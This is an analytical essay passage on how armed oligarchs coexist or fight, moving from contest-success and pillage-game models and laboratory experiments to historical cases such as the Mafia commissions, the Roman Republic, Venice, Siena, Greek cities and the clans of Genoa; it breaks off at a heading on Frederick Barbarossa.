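The exponent m measures decisiveness. When m is 0.5, a contender who fights twice as hard as his rival gets about 59 per cent of the land. When m is 1 he gets two thirds, and when m is 2 he gets 80 per cent. Stone castles probably kept decisiveness low in medieval Germany, since a lord with three times his neighbour's horsemen could not get into the keep, and the princes' artillery raised decisiveness.

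For contenders who start out equal, a few lines of algebra show how much they spend on fighting. Let R₁ and R₂ be the land that two of them hold and f₁ and f₂ the fractions of it they devote to fighting, so that their efforts are f₁R₁ and f₂R₂. In a lasting balance, each holds exactly the land that his effort can win:

R₁/R₂ = (f₁R₁ / f₂R₂)ᵐ

Solving for the ratio of the contenders' land gives R₁/R₂ = (f₁/f₂)ᵏ, where k = m/(1 − m). As m rises from 0.5 to 0.9, k rises from 1 to 9. If one contender devotes a 10 per cent larger share of his land to fighting than his rival does, he ends up with 10 per cent more land than his rival when m = 0.5, and 2.4 times as much when m = 0.9.

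Each contender wants as much land in production as possible. Suppose there are N equals, and one of them raises his fighting fraction f by a hundredth of itself, from 30 per cent to 30.3, say. He gains k(N − 1)/N per cent more land, and the fraction he has left for production shrinks by f/(1 − f) per cent. Nobody wants to change once the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

f = (N − 1)m / (N − m)

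If there are 100 units of land in all, each contender then has 100(1 − m)/(N − m) units in production.

| Contenders | Decisiveness (m) | Share of land spent on fighting | Units left in production for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 44% | 11.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 82% | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 88% | 2.4 |

Going from two contenders to five adds 11 points to the fighting share when decisiveness is 0.5 and 6 points when it is 0.9. Raising decisiveness from 0.5 to 0.9 adds more than 40 points whatever the number of contenders. No contender in the table gains by attacking, but maintaining that balance can take nearly everything they have.

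The balance can break down in two ways. The first is that decisiveness, m, reaches 1. Below 1, differences in size tend to shrink. Suppose two lords devote the same fraction of their land to fighting, but one has twice as much land as the other. If m is 0.5, the ratio of their land falls from 2 to about 1.4 after one round of fighting, then to 1.2, and keeps falling. If m is exactly 1, the ratio stays at 2, and any extra effort by the larger lord increases it. If m is 1.5, the ratio grows to 2.8, then 4.8, then more than 10, and soon the larger lord has all the land.

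The other is poverty. Suppose a contender needs to produce 10 units to feed his household and his fighters. At a decisiveness of 0.5, the land can support five contenders producing 11.1 each, but a sixth would reduce everyone to 9.1. At 0.9, it cannot support even two. Once incomes fall below the minimum, Hirshleifer expects anarchy to give way either to a more organised system, such as a hierarchy, or to a formless condition he calls "amorphy", in which nobody has a lasting holding to defend.

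The algebra assumes that conquered land provides the means for the next round of fighting. This fits a warlord in republican China, who gained a province's taxes and recruits, better than a robber who carries off cattle. If two contenders instead each chose a fixed amount of arms for a single contest over the land, they would spend 45 per cent rather than 82 at a decisiveness of 0.9. There would also be no sharp threshold at 1, since that arises when winning makes a contender stronger in later fighting.

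The ratio formula also rules out disarmament, because a lord with no fighters loses everything to a neighbour with one. Economists have another formula, based on the difference between the two sides' efforts, under which an unarmed lord who faces one horseman keeps nearly half the land. Which formula fits better depends on how hard it is to occupy land when its owner doesn't resist.

In Hirshleifer's model, more contenders mean more waste. Skaperdas (2002) reaches a similar conclusion in *Warlord Competition*, using two models of warlords competing for territory. Unlike competition between firms, which usually makes a society richer, competition by force usually makes it poorer because the competitors use resources for arming and fighting that they could have used for producing. Hirshleifer's model does not fit Iceland, where fewer blocs meant worse fighting, perhaps because his contenders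 fight alone and have no allies or arbitrators to lose.

### Why four can last and three cannot

In Jordan (2006), *Pillage and Property*, contenders can gang up, and any group can rob a weaker one at no cost and with no risk of failure. In Jordan's leading example, a group's power is the total wealth of its members. A robbery succeeds if those who would gain from it have more wealth than those who would lose, and anyone whose holding would stay the same doesn't count. Decisiveness is in effect unlimited, because the slightest advantage wins everything. Jordan's game has stable outcomes besides one owner holding all the land, which is the result the previous model's reasoning would predict.

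Two equal owners cannot rob each other, because neither is stronger. If there are three equal owners, any two of them hold two thirds of the wealth and can take the last third and split it. Each then has half and is safe from the other, so neither has a reason to refrain from attacking the third.

Suppose four lords, A, B, C and D, each hold a quarter of the land, and A and B attack D. If C stays out, A and B win by a half to a quarter and divide D's land, which gives them three eighths each. They can then defeat C by three quarters to a quarter and take his land too, finishing with half each. C can foresee this, so he has reason to side with D from the start to protect his own land, even if he owes D nothing. The two sides are then equal, and the attack fails.

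Shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter are stable for much the same reason. The big lord could defeat either small lord alone, but the other would be next, so the two have reason to fight together, and together they match him. He can't win one of them over as a partner either, because the partner knows he would be the weaker of the two under any division that gave the big lord more than half.

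An equal division among five owners is unstable because four of them can rob the fifth and end up with a quarter each. That new division is stable, so none of the four has to fear being robbed next. Six or seven equal owners also collapse to four, but eight are stable. In general, an equal division is stable only when the number of owners is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on).

Jordan uses a test of stability from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. A set of divisions is stable if no division in it can be overturned in favour of another in it, and every division outside it can be overturned in favour of one inside. When wealth is power, there is exactly one stable set. Whatever the source of power, a stable set contains only a finite number of divisions, so almost every way of dividing the land is unstable.

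This makes the peace among the four lords very precarious, because in the model a slightly better harvest on one estate is enough to start a war. If A has 26 per cent, B and C have 25 each, and D has 24, then A and B together hold 51 per cent. They can rob C and D at the same time and finish with half each, and C cannot save D because the two of them hold only 49 per cent. Real lords could not measure one another so finely, and any real attack involves some losses. Adding small losses from fighting to the model would make the peace somewhat less fragile.

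The argument also depends on C knowing that he is next. Suppose three of the four lords rob the fourth and hold a third of the land each, and then two of the three, picked by chance, rob the other. Each of the original attackers has a two-in-three chance of ending with half the land and a one-in-three chance of ending with nothing. On average he gets a third, more than the quarter he began with. A cautious lord would still refuse to join, but one willing to gamble would accept. Four lords can therefore coexist only if they can foresee who the next victim will be, or if they hate losing much more than they like winning.

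Later papers change the rule for what counts as power, which changes some of the results. In *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015), a group can rob others if it makes up a majority of the people who would gain or lose. If the number of players is odd, there is still a single stable set that treats all players alike. If it is even and at least four, there is none. So four equal holders can be safe when wealth decides fights, but that result does not hold when headcount decides them. In *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (2023), Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara let some members add more to a group's power than others. With three players, there is then at most one stable set, and sometimes none.

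The number four is therefore special only under one assumption about power. The bystander's reasoning holds up better, because it requires only that the victim's fall would leave the bystander exposed. It also refines the earlier suggestion that neutral parties restrain lords. Neutrals help when they expect to be threatened next, but not when the attackers can credibly stop after one victim, as the four can after robbing the fifth.

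Players in Jordan's game produce nothing and only divide a fixed amount. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) adds production and finds that the balance of power is usually too delicate to support every efficient outcome. For example, if four lords have one unit each and A discovers how to double his, nobody has lost anything. But A and any partner now have three units against two and can rob the other two lords, who therefore had good reason to stop A from improving his land.

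### Staying poor to stay safe

Bates, Greif and Singh (2002), in *Organizing Violence*, centre their model on what rivals give up to keep the peace. Two equal players, who can be individuals, clans or whole tribes, divide their time between work, military training and leisure. Each then sees what the other has done and decides whether to raid. A raid captures part of the victim's income, and that part is larger when the raider is better trained or the victim is worse trained.

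If the players meet only once, unarmed peace is unlikely, because each player's last hour of work must bring in at least as much as he could seize with his first hour of training. If an hour's training lets him carry off 2 per cent of a neighbour's unguarded harvest of 100, he will raid unless his last hour of work is worth at least 2. The condition gets harder to meet as people become richer, because there is more to steal and an extra hour of work usually adds less. So both players train. Neither gains from raiding, because each takes as much as he loses, and both are poorer for the time they spent training.

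Neighbours who expect to go on living beside each other can do better. Each can promise not to raid as long as the other never does, and threaten to arm permanently if he does. This works if both care enough about the future. When they care less, they can still reduce the temptation to raid by having less to steal. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. Each neighbour counts all his future losses as two years' worth, and gets 36 from each year of permanent hostility. A raid captures half of an unguarded harvest, or a fifth of a guarded one.

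| Arrangement | Harvest | Value of a year, after toil and guard duty | Gain from one raid | Future loss from permanent hostility | Does peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, working fully | 100 | 58 | 50 | 44 | No |
| Unarmed, working less | 60 | 52 | 30 | 32 | Yes |
| Armed, working hard | 90 | 54 | 18 | 36 | Yes |

Both players would be best off producing plenty and keeping no weapons, but neither can trust the other not to steal. They can have peace without weapons if they work little, stay poor and spend the rest of their time idle. Or they can keep guards and skirmish a little, which wastes effort but lets them work more, and in this example leaves both better off. Bates and colleagues conclude that people without a state have to choose between prosperity and peace, and that being armed can be better for everyone.

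Their examples are England in the thirteenth century and Kenya in the twentieth. Flemish demand for wool made English land more valuable, and magnates such as William Marshal spent their wealth on armed followings. Marshal is an imperfect example because he died in 1219, rather early in the boom. The Kenyan case fits better. The Kikuyu had no kings or chiefs, and the growth of Nairobi and the coffee trade raised the value of their land just as white settlers were taking much of it. Families first sued one another over boundaries, partly to discourage suits against themselves. In one community, legal costs exceeded all other costs of production. Killings followed during the Mau Mau rebellion, in which over 2,000 Kikuyu and 32 white settlers died.

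Lawsuits and rising land values also preceded the worst years in Clay County, so the pattern may be common. Neither the English nor the Kenyan case tests the model, though, because something besides wealth was changing in both. In Kenya, a colonial government had seized land and nationalist politicians were looking for supporters. The cases were chosen to illustrate the model, and a test would also need examples of rich, stateless districts that stayed quiet.

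The model has only two players and assumes that neither can wipe out the other, which is a large assumption for oligarchs. The threat of permanent hostility deters a raider only if the victim survives to carry it out, and Iceland's great families did lose estates and leaders for good. Bates and colleagues argue that more players would make unarmed peace even less likely if the players could not cooperate in using force. In Jordan's game they can cooperate, and a bystander who joins the victim can defeat attacks that would succeed against the victim alone. Adding players can therefore make peace more or less likely, depending on whether neutrals can organise in time.

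Owners can escape the choice between poverty and arms by paying taxes to a specialist in violence who punishes raiders. They stop arming themselves, and the specialist refrains from robbing them because the taxes are worth more in the long run than the loot. The taxes must be high enough that he doesn't gain more by robbing the owners, but low enough that the owners don't prefer to defend themselves. Punishing a tax-dodger means seizing his property, which alarms everyone and ends the arrangement, so a specialist who is doing very well out of taxes may prefer to let the dodger off. Owners who expect this have little reason to pay.

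The specialist also has reason to behave because the owners could arm again and stop paying. In Liberia in the 1980s, government revenue fell as exports declined and American subsidies shrank, and the government's soldiers turned to harassing citizens and extorting money from firms. Citizens stopped paying taxes, and businesses hired their own protection. English lords had gone in the opposite direction. By the reign of Richard II, a parliament full of magnates with private retinues was repeatedly asking for limits on such retinues. Each lord would have been better off if they had all disarmed, but worse off if he had done so alone.

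### What happened in the laboratory

Experimenters, unlike historians, can vary decisiveness while holding everything else constant. In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects to test what Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. He argued that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have more reason to fight.

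For example, a rich player has 28 tokens and a poor one has 12. Each splits his tokens between fighting and producing, everything they produce goes into one pot, and they divide the pot in proportion to fighting effort, so decisiveness is 1. For either player, moving a token from producing to fighting shrinks the pot by one token and adds the same extra claim on it. Both therefore spend 10 tokens on fighting. The rich player has 18 left to produce with and the poor one has 2, and they split the resulting 20 equally. The poor player catches up by devoting five sixths of his tokens to fighting, while the rich one devotes a little over a third.

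If decisiveness is 4, the poor player puts all 12 of his tokens into the fight and the rich player puts in about 15. The rich player ends up with 71 per cent of a pot of only 13, a slightly larger share than the 70 per cent of tokens he began with, but both are much poorer than if they had not fought.

The experiments came out broadly this way. *The Paradox of Power* (2008), a later summary by Durham and her co-authors, reports that poorer subjects often improved their position, and that the richer side gained relative to them only when decisiveness was high enough. A fortune therefore does not automatically protect an oligarch. A small landowner who spends almost everything on fighters can be a serious problem for a great one, as the German knights with their thirty horsemen were for cities and dukes.

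These experiments tested how rivals divide an income when each player's starting tokens are safe. They support the general claim that decisiveness determines who benefits from a fight. They did not test whether coexistence breaks down when decisiveness reaches 1, because no subject could lose his tokens for good and drop out.

In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson gave participants a commodity they could use to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. In one version, participants could form groups and pool what they had. The experimenters wanted to see how such groups would behave because the philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined people without a state forming protective associations. Groups did not lead to more cooperation, and may have made conflict worse. The experiment does not refute Jordan's mathematics, because his model guarantees that the stronger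 side wins and the experiment did not. But it suggests that people who can form alliances will not reliably use them to defend victims.

*Competition or Collusion*, a laboratory study that Bart Wilson also worked on, adds the peasants who fed the lords, whom these set-ups leave out. Subjects playing elites could use violence against one another and collect tribute from subjects playing peasants. Violence among the elites rose sharply when they had greater access to the peasants, while elites with limited access took markedly more tribute.

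## Ruling oligarchy: armed men who govern together

The contenders in these models and experiments can make promises and alliances, but they have no common government. Armed owners who set one up form a ruling oligarchy. According to Hägel in La Vie des idées, they do this to limit fighting among themselves and better defend against outside attack and revolt from below. They usually rotate offices, which Meilaender explains as a way to keep any one of them from dominating the rest.

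Winters expects joint rule to be more stable the more its members disarm. Much depends on whether an outvoted member can expect to gain by fighting. Suppose he would lose L if the council's decision stood, has a chance p of reversing it by force, and would lose c by fighting. He can expect to gain if p × L is greater than c. If he has his own army, p may be one half, so when c is 10 he will accept a loss of 15 but not one of 30. If he has given up his army and p is one in twenty, he will accept any loss below 200. By this reasoning, armed oligarchs can govern together for a long time if their government decides only matters in which each member has little to lose.

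Members can disarm to different degrees. The bosses on a Mafia commission keep all their men and guns. Roman senators led armies outside the city of Rome but accepted that nobody could command troops inside it. Venetian nobles kept no private forces and relied on ships, guards and hired soldiers under their common government. *Civil Oligarchies* (Winters, 2012) defines a civil oligarchy as one in which no oligarchs rule, and those who hold office do not hold it as oligarchs. Venice does not fit this definition, even though its oligarchs had disarmed, because its nobles held every important office by virtue of being nobles.

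### The Mafia commissions

In the American Mafia, or Cosa Nostra, only the bosses were armed in the sense that matters here. *Cosa Nostra Courts* (Thompson, 2022) reconstructed the organisation's rules, mostly from FBI reports written between 1959 and 1977. A soldier could not kill anyone, inside the organisation or outside it, without his boss's permission, and he risked death for hitting another member. A boss could order a killing without permission, unless the victim was another boss.

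The bosses created their Commission after the New York families went to war in 1930 and 1931. The winner, Salvatore Maranzano, declared himself boss of all bosses, and within months Charles "Lucky" Luciano had him killed. Luciano and the other bosses then replaced the title with a committee. According to Thompson, it had nine members, five of them from New York, and decided by majority vote.

The Commission judged disputes between families and heard appeals from members who thought their boss had treated them unfairly. A federal case in UNODC's *Case Law Database* shows that the Commission also had to approve the killing of any boss. It ran the Bonanno family directly for most of the 1970s, while that family fought over its leadership. In 1979 the Commission had the family's boss, Carmine Galante, murdered along with two of his associates. It had no gunmen of its own, so the member families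 had to carry out its sentences.

The Commission left most matters alone. A former boss told a presidential commission in the 1980s that the Commission settled problems between families but had no say in whom a family killed or did business with. Armed men could accept a court with so little authority. Bosses were also reluctant to use it. Angelo Bruno of Philadelphia pressed two quarrelling men to settle because taking the case to the Commission would make everyone involved look ridiculous.

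A family's boss had a financial reason to settle quarrels among his men, because they gave him a share of their illegal profits, often about a tenth. If a police investigation cost each of 100 soldiers $10, a boss who took 10 per cent lost $100, about ten times as much as any of them. Commission members took no share of one another's income. Thompson thinks this made them more impartial judges, which is plausible, but it also meant they had less reason to stop a war between two other families.

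The Commission did worst when it had to restrain a boss or a man who wanted to become one. In 1961 the Gallo brothers, members of the Profaci family, kidnapped four of its senior members, and the two sides fought for about two years. By most accounts, Joseph Bonanno and another boss, Joseph Magliocco, then planned to murder two fellow members of the Commission. They chose Joseph Colombo to arrange the murders, but he warned the intended victims. Magliocco confessed and stepped down. Bonanno refused to appear before the Commission, and when the other bosses replaced him, his family split into factions that fought until about 1968. In December 1985 John Gotti had his own boss, Paul Castellano, shot without the Commission's approval and took over the family. Other bosses allied with Castellano killed Gotti's underboss with a car bomb, but Gotti remained boss.

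Thompson nonetheless judges the courts a success, relying largely on what members told the FBI or wrote in their memoirs. Bonanno, one of his main witnesses, called the Commission "an agent of harmony", though it had deposed him. The soldier Joseph Valachi reported hearings almost every day in New York. This is good evidence that members used the courts, and that most quarrels between soldiers ended without a killing. It is much weaker evidence about quarrels between bosses, which were rarer and had no stronger judge to settle them.

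Sicily's Mafia families set up a provincial commission in 1957, but it failed within a few years. In 1962 a quarrel over a heroin shipment turned into a war. After a car bomb meant for one of the bosses killed seven police officers and soldiers in June 1963, the state arrested so many members that the families dissolved the commission. They revived it in the 1970s, and Salvatore Riina of Corleone filled it with his allies. In 1981 his gunmen killed Stefano Bontate and Salvatore Inzerillo, two bosses on the commission, and over the next two years they killed several hundred more people. Riina kept the commission and ruled through it. Its majority vote could not protect the minority, because Riina had already recruited more loyal gunmen than the other bosses, including some inside his rivals' families.

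### Mafias with and without a commission

The sociologist Maurizio Catino makes the broadest comparison in *Mafia organizations* (2019), where he studies seven mafias and examines, among other things, why some commit many more murders than others. He separates vertical mafias, in which a higher body coordinates the families, from horizontal ones, in which the families or clans act on their own. Among the Italian mafias, he finds that vertical ones commit fewer ordinary murders but can fight the state more effectively. Thompson cites Catino's count of at least 231 officials and other prominent people whom the Sicilian Mafia has killed since the second half of the nineteenth century. So a commission may reduce killings among its members and help them to kill outsiders.

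The best evidence of what happens without such a body comes from the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in southern Italy. Its clans had the right, and to some extent the duty, to avenge injuries themselves, and even the most respected members had no authority to step in. The first 'Ndrangheta war killed 233 people, and the second, which ended in 1991, killed around 700. That year the clans created a body called La Provincia and agreed to bring their disputes to it before using arms. A former member, Giacomo Lauro, credited it with ending all the wars in the province of Reggio Calabria. Feuds became much rarer but did not stop. Two clans from the village of San Luca began one in 1991 that led to the shooting of six men outside a restaurant in Duisburg, Germany, in 2007.

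Thompson also compares rates of mafia-related murder, which averaged 2.6 a year per 100,000 people in Calabria between 1983 and 2012, by Catino's count, and 0.43 in New York City between 1970 and 2003. The sixfold gap exaggerates the difference. New York had about 7.5 million people and Calabria about two million, so the rates imply roughly 32 killings a year in the city and 52 in Calabria. Rates per resident are also a poor measure of how often mafiosi killed one another, which depends on how many mafiosi there were. And the Calabrian figures include two decades after La Provincia began, so they don't represent a mafia without a commission.

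The number of cases is also small. Reuter and Paoli (2020) disagree with Catino's inclusion of the Neapolitan Camorra and the Russian mafia. If they are right about the Camorra, the Italian comparison includes only Sicily and Calabria, which differ in much besides their commissions. For example, Calabrian clans recruited almost entirely by blood and marriage, so an insult to one man easily involved all his relatives.

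Thompson's own explanation is that mafias set up courts once violence starts to draw too much attention. In 1931 the New York police reportedly told the boss Joe Masseria to end the fighting or see everyone arrested. Italian mafias could bribe and intimidate officials more cheaply, so they put up with open violence for longer. In 2022 Thompson gave this attention as the cause, rather than the losses from the fighting itself. The published version, *The Industrial Organization of the Mafia* (Thompson 2024), includes both, since violent disputes used up resources and were destructive as well as raising the group's profile. The broader account is easier to believe, but it makes the dates of the commissions weaker evidence for either cause, because a large war increases both the attention and the losses.

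### Rome: arms outside the city

Syme's *Oligarchy at Rome* presents the Roman Republic to political scientists as the model oligarchy. The Republic's leading men were great landowners who commanded armies, and they kept those armies out of the city. A general lost his command if he crossed the *pomerium*, the sacred boundary around Rome. The exception was the day of a triumph, a victory parade that the senate could grant him. Inside the boundary, a consul's attendants took the axes out of their bundles of rods to show that he could not put a citizen to death without appeal. The assembly that elected the consuls had to meet outside the boundary because its voters assembled as an army.

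Rome's two consuls shared the highest office for one year, and either could block the other. When they campaigned together, they usually commanded on alternate days. In an emergency, one of them could name a dictator, whose powers lasted six months at most. A general normally led his legions for a season or two and then came home, so the men had little time to become attached to him. As Hägel summarises it, Winters thinks these arrangements were mainly meant to stop any one oligarch from ruling alone while all of them protected their fortunes.

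The city remained violent despite the rules. Rome had no police, and rich men could use their slaves, clients and sometimes gladiators as fighters. In 133 BCE a crowd of senators and their followers used clubs and pieces of broken benches to beat to death Tiberius Gracchus, a tribune who was giving public land to the poor. In the 50s BCE two politicians, Clodius and Milo, led rival gangs that broke up elections until Milo's men killed Clodius on the road south of Rome. Senators could survive this kind of fighting as a class because a gang strong enough to control a street was still too weak to take a province.

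Longer wars weakened the arrangement. From 326 BCE the Romans let some consuls keep their commands after their year ended. By the second century BCE, wars in Spain and the East kept the same soldiers abroad for years. Soldiers swore an oath to their general, and by the first century many of them owned no land and looked to him for a farm when they left the army. Many historians now think this change was more gradual than earlier accounts, which traced it to Gaius Marius's enrolment of landless volunteers in 107 BCE.

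In 88 BCE an assembly transferred command of a potentially lucrative war in the east from the consul Sulla to Marius. Sulla went to his army in southern Italy and told the soldiers. The historian Appian reports that they feared Marius would take other troops east and they would miss the plunder. All but one of Sulla's senior officers left him, but the soldiers followed him into Rome. After that, an oligarch who stood to lose a great deal from a vote had a good chance of reversing it by force.

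After a second civil war, Sulla posted lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, and the state auctioned their estates. Roman oligarchs had not faced a threat on this scale from a fellow oligarch for centuries. Others saw that they needed armies of their own. Pompey, at 23, had already raised three legions for Sulla from the region where his family had its estates. Crassus, who grew rich by buying the estates of Sulla's victims, used to say that nobody was rich unless he could feed an army on his income. Julius Caesar received command of Gaul for five years and then for another five. In 49 BCE the senate ordered him to give up his army, which would have left him to face his enemies, and probably a prosecution, without it. He marched into Italy instead, and only one of his leading officers deserted him. After almost two decades of civil war, his heir Augustus became sole ruler.

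### Venice: a common force

According to the economic historian Epstein, Italian city-states could raise armies and enforce the death penalty. In Venice the nobles held these powers jointly. The state built and owned the large merchant galleys and auctioned the right to use them for a voyage. When Venice conquered territory on the mainland in the fifteenth century, it hired outside captains for its land army and sent nobles along to watch them. In 1432, when the government suspected its most famous captain, Carmagnola, of negotiating with the enemy, it invited him to Venice and beheaded him.

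The nobles sat in the Great Council, which became in effect hereditary from 1297. It grew to more than a thousand members and filled most offices for terms of a year or so. An official usually had to wait before he could hold the same post again. The doge, the head of state, served for life, so the nobles limited him in other ways. His oath of office grew longer with each election. He could not open official letters alone, and in later centuries a committee investigated his conduct after his death and could fine his heirs.

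From 1268 the nobles chose the doge by a procedure that mixed lot with election.

| Step | How they formed the panel | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, from the Great Council | 30 |
| 2 | Lot, from the thirty | 9 |
| 3 | Vote of the nine, at least 7 for each name | 40 |
| 4 | Lot, from the forty | 12 |
| 5 | Vote of the twelve, at least 9 for each name | 25 |
| 6 | Lot, from the twenty-five | 9 |
| 7 | Vote of the nine, at least 7 for each name | 45 |
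| 8 | Lot, from the forty-five | 11 |
| 9 | Vote of the eleven, at least 9 for each name | 41 |
| 10 | Vote of the forty-one, at least 25 votes | the doge |

Drawing lots made it hard to know whom to bribe or threaten, and the high thresholds protected minorities. If the draws were purely random, a faction with 60 per cent of the Great Council would get seven or more of the first nine places, enough to name all forty by itself, only 23 per cent of the time. A faction with 30 per cent would almost never manage that, but 54 per cent of the time it would get at least three places, enough to veto any name. Any faction then had to be lucky again at the later stages. Rules against close relatives sitting on the same panel made control even harder. The winners were mostly old men whom few people strongly opposed.

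Some nobles still tried force. In June 1310 Marco Querini, his son-in-law Bajamonte Tiepolo and Badoero Badoer led armed followers against the doge, and lost. The government beheaded Badoer, exiled Tiepolo and pulled down his house. It also created the Council of Ten to hunt for the remaining conspirators, and later made it permanent. The Ten could act secretly and punish a noble with death, which made them a possible danger to everyone else. So members served one-year terms and could not serve two in a row, no two could come from the same family, and the three heads changed every month.

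In April 1355 the Ten discovered that the doge, Marin Falier, was plotting with shipyard workers and sailors to make himself prince. He had to recruit them because his office gave him no troops who would obey him against the other nobles. Some of the conspirators had warned noble friends to stay at home, and the friends reported them. The Ten had Falier beheaded within days, and the nobles continued to govern Venice until Napoleon arrived in 1797.

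### Siena: armed families outside the government

Three weeks before Falier's death, an oligarchy in Siena fell. Groups of nine men, mostly rich merchants and bankers, had governed the city since 1287. Each group served for two months, living together in the town hall, and its members then had to wait twenty months before serving again. Relatives and business partners could not serve together. In later years the city chose the Nine by lot from a list prepared in advance. Like many Italian cities, including Genoa, Siena hired a judge from elsewhere.

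The Nine excluded the most violent people. A law of 1277 had already barred members of some fifty noble families from the highest office. These families, such as the Tolomei and the Salimbeni, had towers in the city, castles in the countryside and long feuds with one another. They could still serve as ambassadors, commanders and financial officials. Siena's governors relied on a common force, but some of the richest men in its territory kept their own. Siena is therefore an awkward example of ruling oligarchy if the governing body is supposed to consist of the oligarchs.

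The exclusion delayed the Nine's fall. In 1318 members of the Tolomei family joined butchers and notaries in a revolt, which the Nine's guards defeated. But when the emperor Charles IV came to Siena in March 1355, leading noble families that had often fought one another joined with the poorer artisans and overthrew the Nine. Rotation had kept any one of the Nine from becoming too strong, but it did not restrain men who were already strong and were excluded from it. Governments in Siena changed repeatedly over the next half century.

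### Greek oligarchies and the trouble with Athens

Greek cities offer many more cases, though less information about each. Simonton calls the evidence for how oligarchies governed "lamentably thin", but he disagrees with the ancient historian Moses Finley that this rules out any meaningful discussion. He argues that oligarchy in the classical period arose in reaction to democracy. The few had to keep cooperating because a quarrel among them gave the many a chance to challenge their rule. They shared power, repressed selected opponents and rewarded informers.

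Aristotle recommends six-month terms where the ruling group is large, so that everyone in it gets a turn. In the cities of Boeotia, in central Greece, the men who met a property qualification sat in four councils, which took turns preparing business. A decision needed the approval of all four. Aristotle thought that a united oligarchy was hard to overthrow from within, and gave the Thessalian city of Pharsalus as an example.

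These arrangements failed when one member got hold of soldiers. Oligarchs who distrusted the people hired mercenaries, and their commander could make himself tyrant, as Timophanes did at Corinth in the 360s BCE before his brother helped to kill him. Aristotle adds that oligarchs who distrusted each other sometimes handed the city's defence to mercenaries under a neutral commander, who then took control of both sides. At Thebes in 382 BCE, Leontiades and Ismenias held the same high office and led rival factions. Leontiades let a passing Spartan army into the citadel and had Ismenias arrested. Aristotle was listing ways that oligarchies collapse, so his cases are little evidence of how often sharing power worked.

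Winters also counts democratic Athens as a ruling oligarchy, arguing that the richest citizens filled the top offices. Hägel objects in La Vie des idées that Winters never shows how the rich used those offices to defend their wealth. In addition, many of the wealthiest residents were foreigners, who could not hold office. Hägel finds the argument more convincing, though also trivial, if all the citizens together count as an oligarchy over the slaves.

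The Athenians' behaviour supports Hägel. They filled most offices by lot from the whole citizen body, and paid poor men to serve on juries that could ruin a rich man. Groups of oligarchs overthrew the democracy twice, in 411 and 404 BCE, which they would have had little reason to do if they already ruled. The second group, known as the Thirty, is a much better example of a ruling oligarchy. They governed jointly, backed by a Spartan garrison, limited political rights to 3,000 men, and disarmed everyone else. Then they began killing rich foreigners for their property. When Theramenes, one of the Thirty, objected, his colleague Critias struck him off the list of the 3,000 and had him executed. Their rule lasted about eight months.

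### Whether the rules made the peace

Venice's nobles may have rotated offices because they were already at peace, and the rules may have done little to create that peace. The nobles made their money from trade, which depended on convoys and a common navy, and at first they had no castles or peasants on the mainland to fight with. Oligarchs who already trust one another also find it easier to disarm, so stability could be the cause of disarmament in the link Winters finds between the two.

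The order of events is evidence against the simplest version of this objection. Venice adopted its method of electing the doge in 1268, soon after street fighting between supporters of two great families, and created the Ten in response to an armed revolt. The American and Calabrian bosses set up their commissions just after their worst wars. But killings would probably have fallen after those wars anyway, because the fighting had killed or exhausted some of the people who wanted it. Rome's rules keeping commands short weakened long before the Republic collapsed, as we would expect if they had kept the peace. But the conquests that lengthened the commands also made them far more valuable, and we can't separate the two effects from the history.

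Florence provides a better test because it had much the same devices as Siena. From 1328 it chose its chief officials by lot for two-month terms. After 1434 Cosimo de' Medici's allies controlled which names went into the bags for the draw, and his family dominated the city for sixty years while the officials still changed every two months. Cosimo did not need a private army to do this. The lot protected Florentine oligarchs from anyone trying to influence a draw, but it could not protect them once one faction controlled who was eligible.

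## A hired judge and a common enemy: the clans of Genoa

Genoa's great families kept their own fighters, as the Mafia's bosses did. In the 1190s they began hiring an outsider to govern them. *Building a State* (Greif 2006), a chapter of Avner Greif's book on medieval institutions, explains why this arrangement kept the peace for so long and why it eventually stopped working. Greif is a Stanford economist who co-authored the model in which neighbours stay poor to stay safe. The historian Robert Lopez described the Italian city-republics as run by merchants for merchants. Greif objects that Genoa's traders were often the same people who fought in its streets, so the quiet years need explaining as much as the wars do.

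### Peace at the price of trade

In the late eleventh century Genoa belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, but civil war in Germany kept the emperor from governing it. Soon after 1096 its citizens swore an oath to form a commune led by elected consuls. They had to renew the oath every few years. In Greif's account the two most important clans were the Manecianos and the Carmadinos. Each was a group of families descended from a tenth-century viscount, with the wealth and men to launch large raids.

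The Genoese made money at sea by piracy and by trading under privileges, such as a quarter in a foreign port, lower customs duties or certain legal rights. Rulers granted these privileges to cities to gain their fleets as allies, or at least to stop their raids.

In Greif's model, two clans decide in each period whether to raid together, and they share the income from raids and privileges. Each then spends part of its share on armed supporters and decides whether to attack the other. A clan that wins takes all the income from privileges from then on, but the joint raids end. The clans stay at peace if each has enough supporters that the other would expect an attack to be unprofitable, given the income it would lose from future raids.

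A new privilege upsets this balance. Control of the city becomes worth more, and one more coast is closed to raiders, so the clans lose less by fighting each other. Each then needs more supporters to be as safe as before. A clan will therefore turn down a privilege that brings it less than the extra supporters cost, even if it would raise the two clans' combined income.

Greif's best evidence that this happened is a comparison with Pisa. Throughout the twelfth century Pisa had no more than 60 per cent of Genoa's population, yet by 1154 it had privileges from Byzantium to Spain. Genoa had them in the Crusader states, Sardinia, Barcelona and a few other places, and apparently none in Egypt, Sicily or North Africa. One clan, the Visconti, dominated Pisa. It held 65 per cent of the known leadership posts until 1153 and had no equally strong rival to fear. The comparison covers only two cities,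 but Pisa's location was no better than Genoa's, so geography doesn't explain the difference.

The lists of consuls fit the model too. Members of both clans served between 1102 and 1105, when Genoa was gaining privileges from the First Crusade, but they did not serve together again for 49 years. Members of the Maneciano clan had stayed in the East to govern Genoa's new possessions, and in time they refused to pay the commune its annual lease. The clan already had its income, and further privileges would only have strengthened its rivals. From 1123 the Carmadinos were the leading clan in the consulate, and Genoa turned west. It stayed out of the Second Crusade of 1147 and sent its forces to Spain instead.

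The city was at peace in these years, but the clans were preparing for war. By 1143 they were buying land and building walled enclaves with towers.

### Frederick Barbarossa

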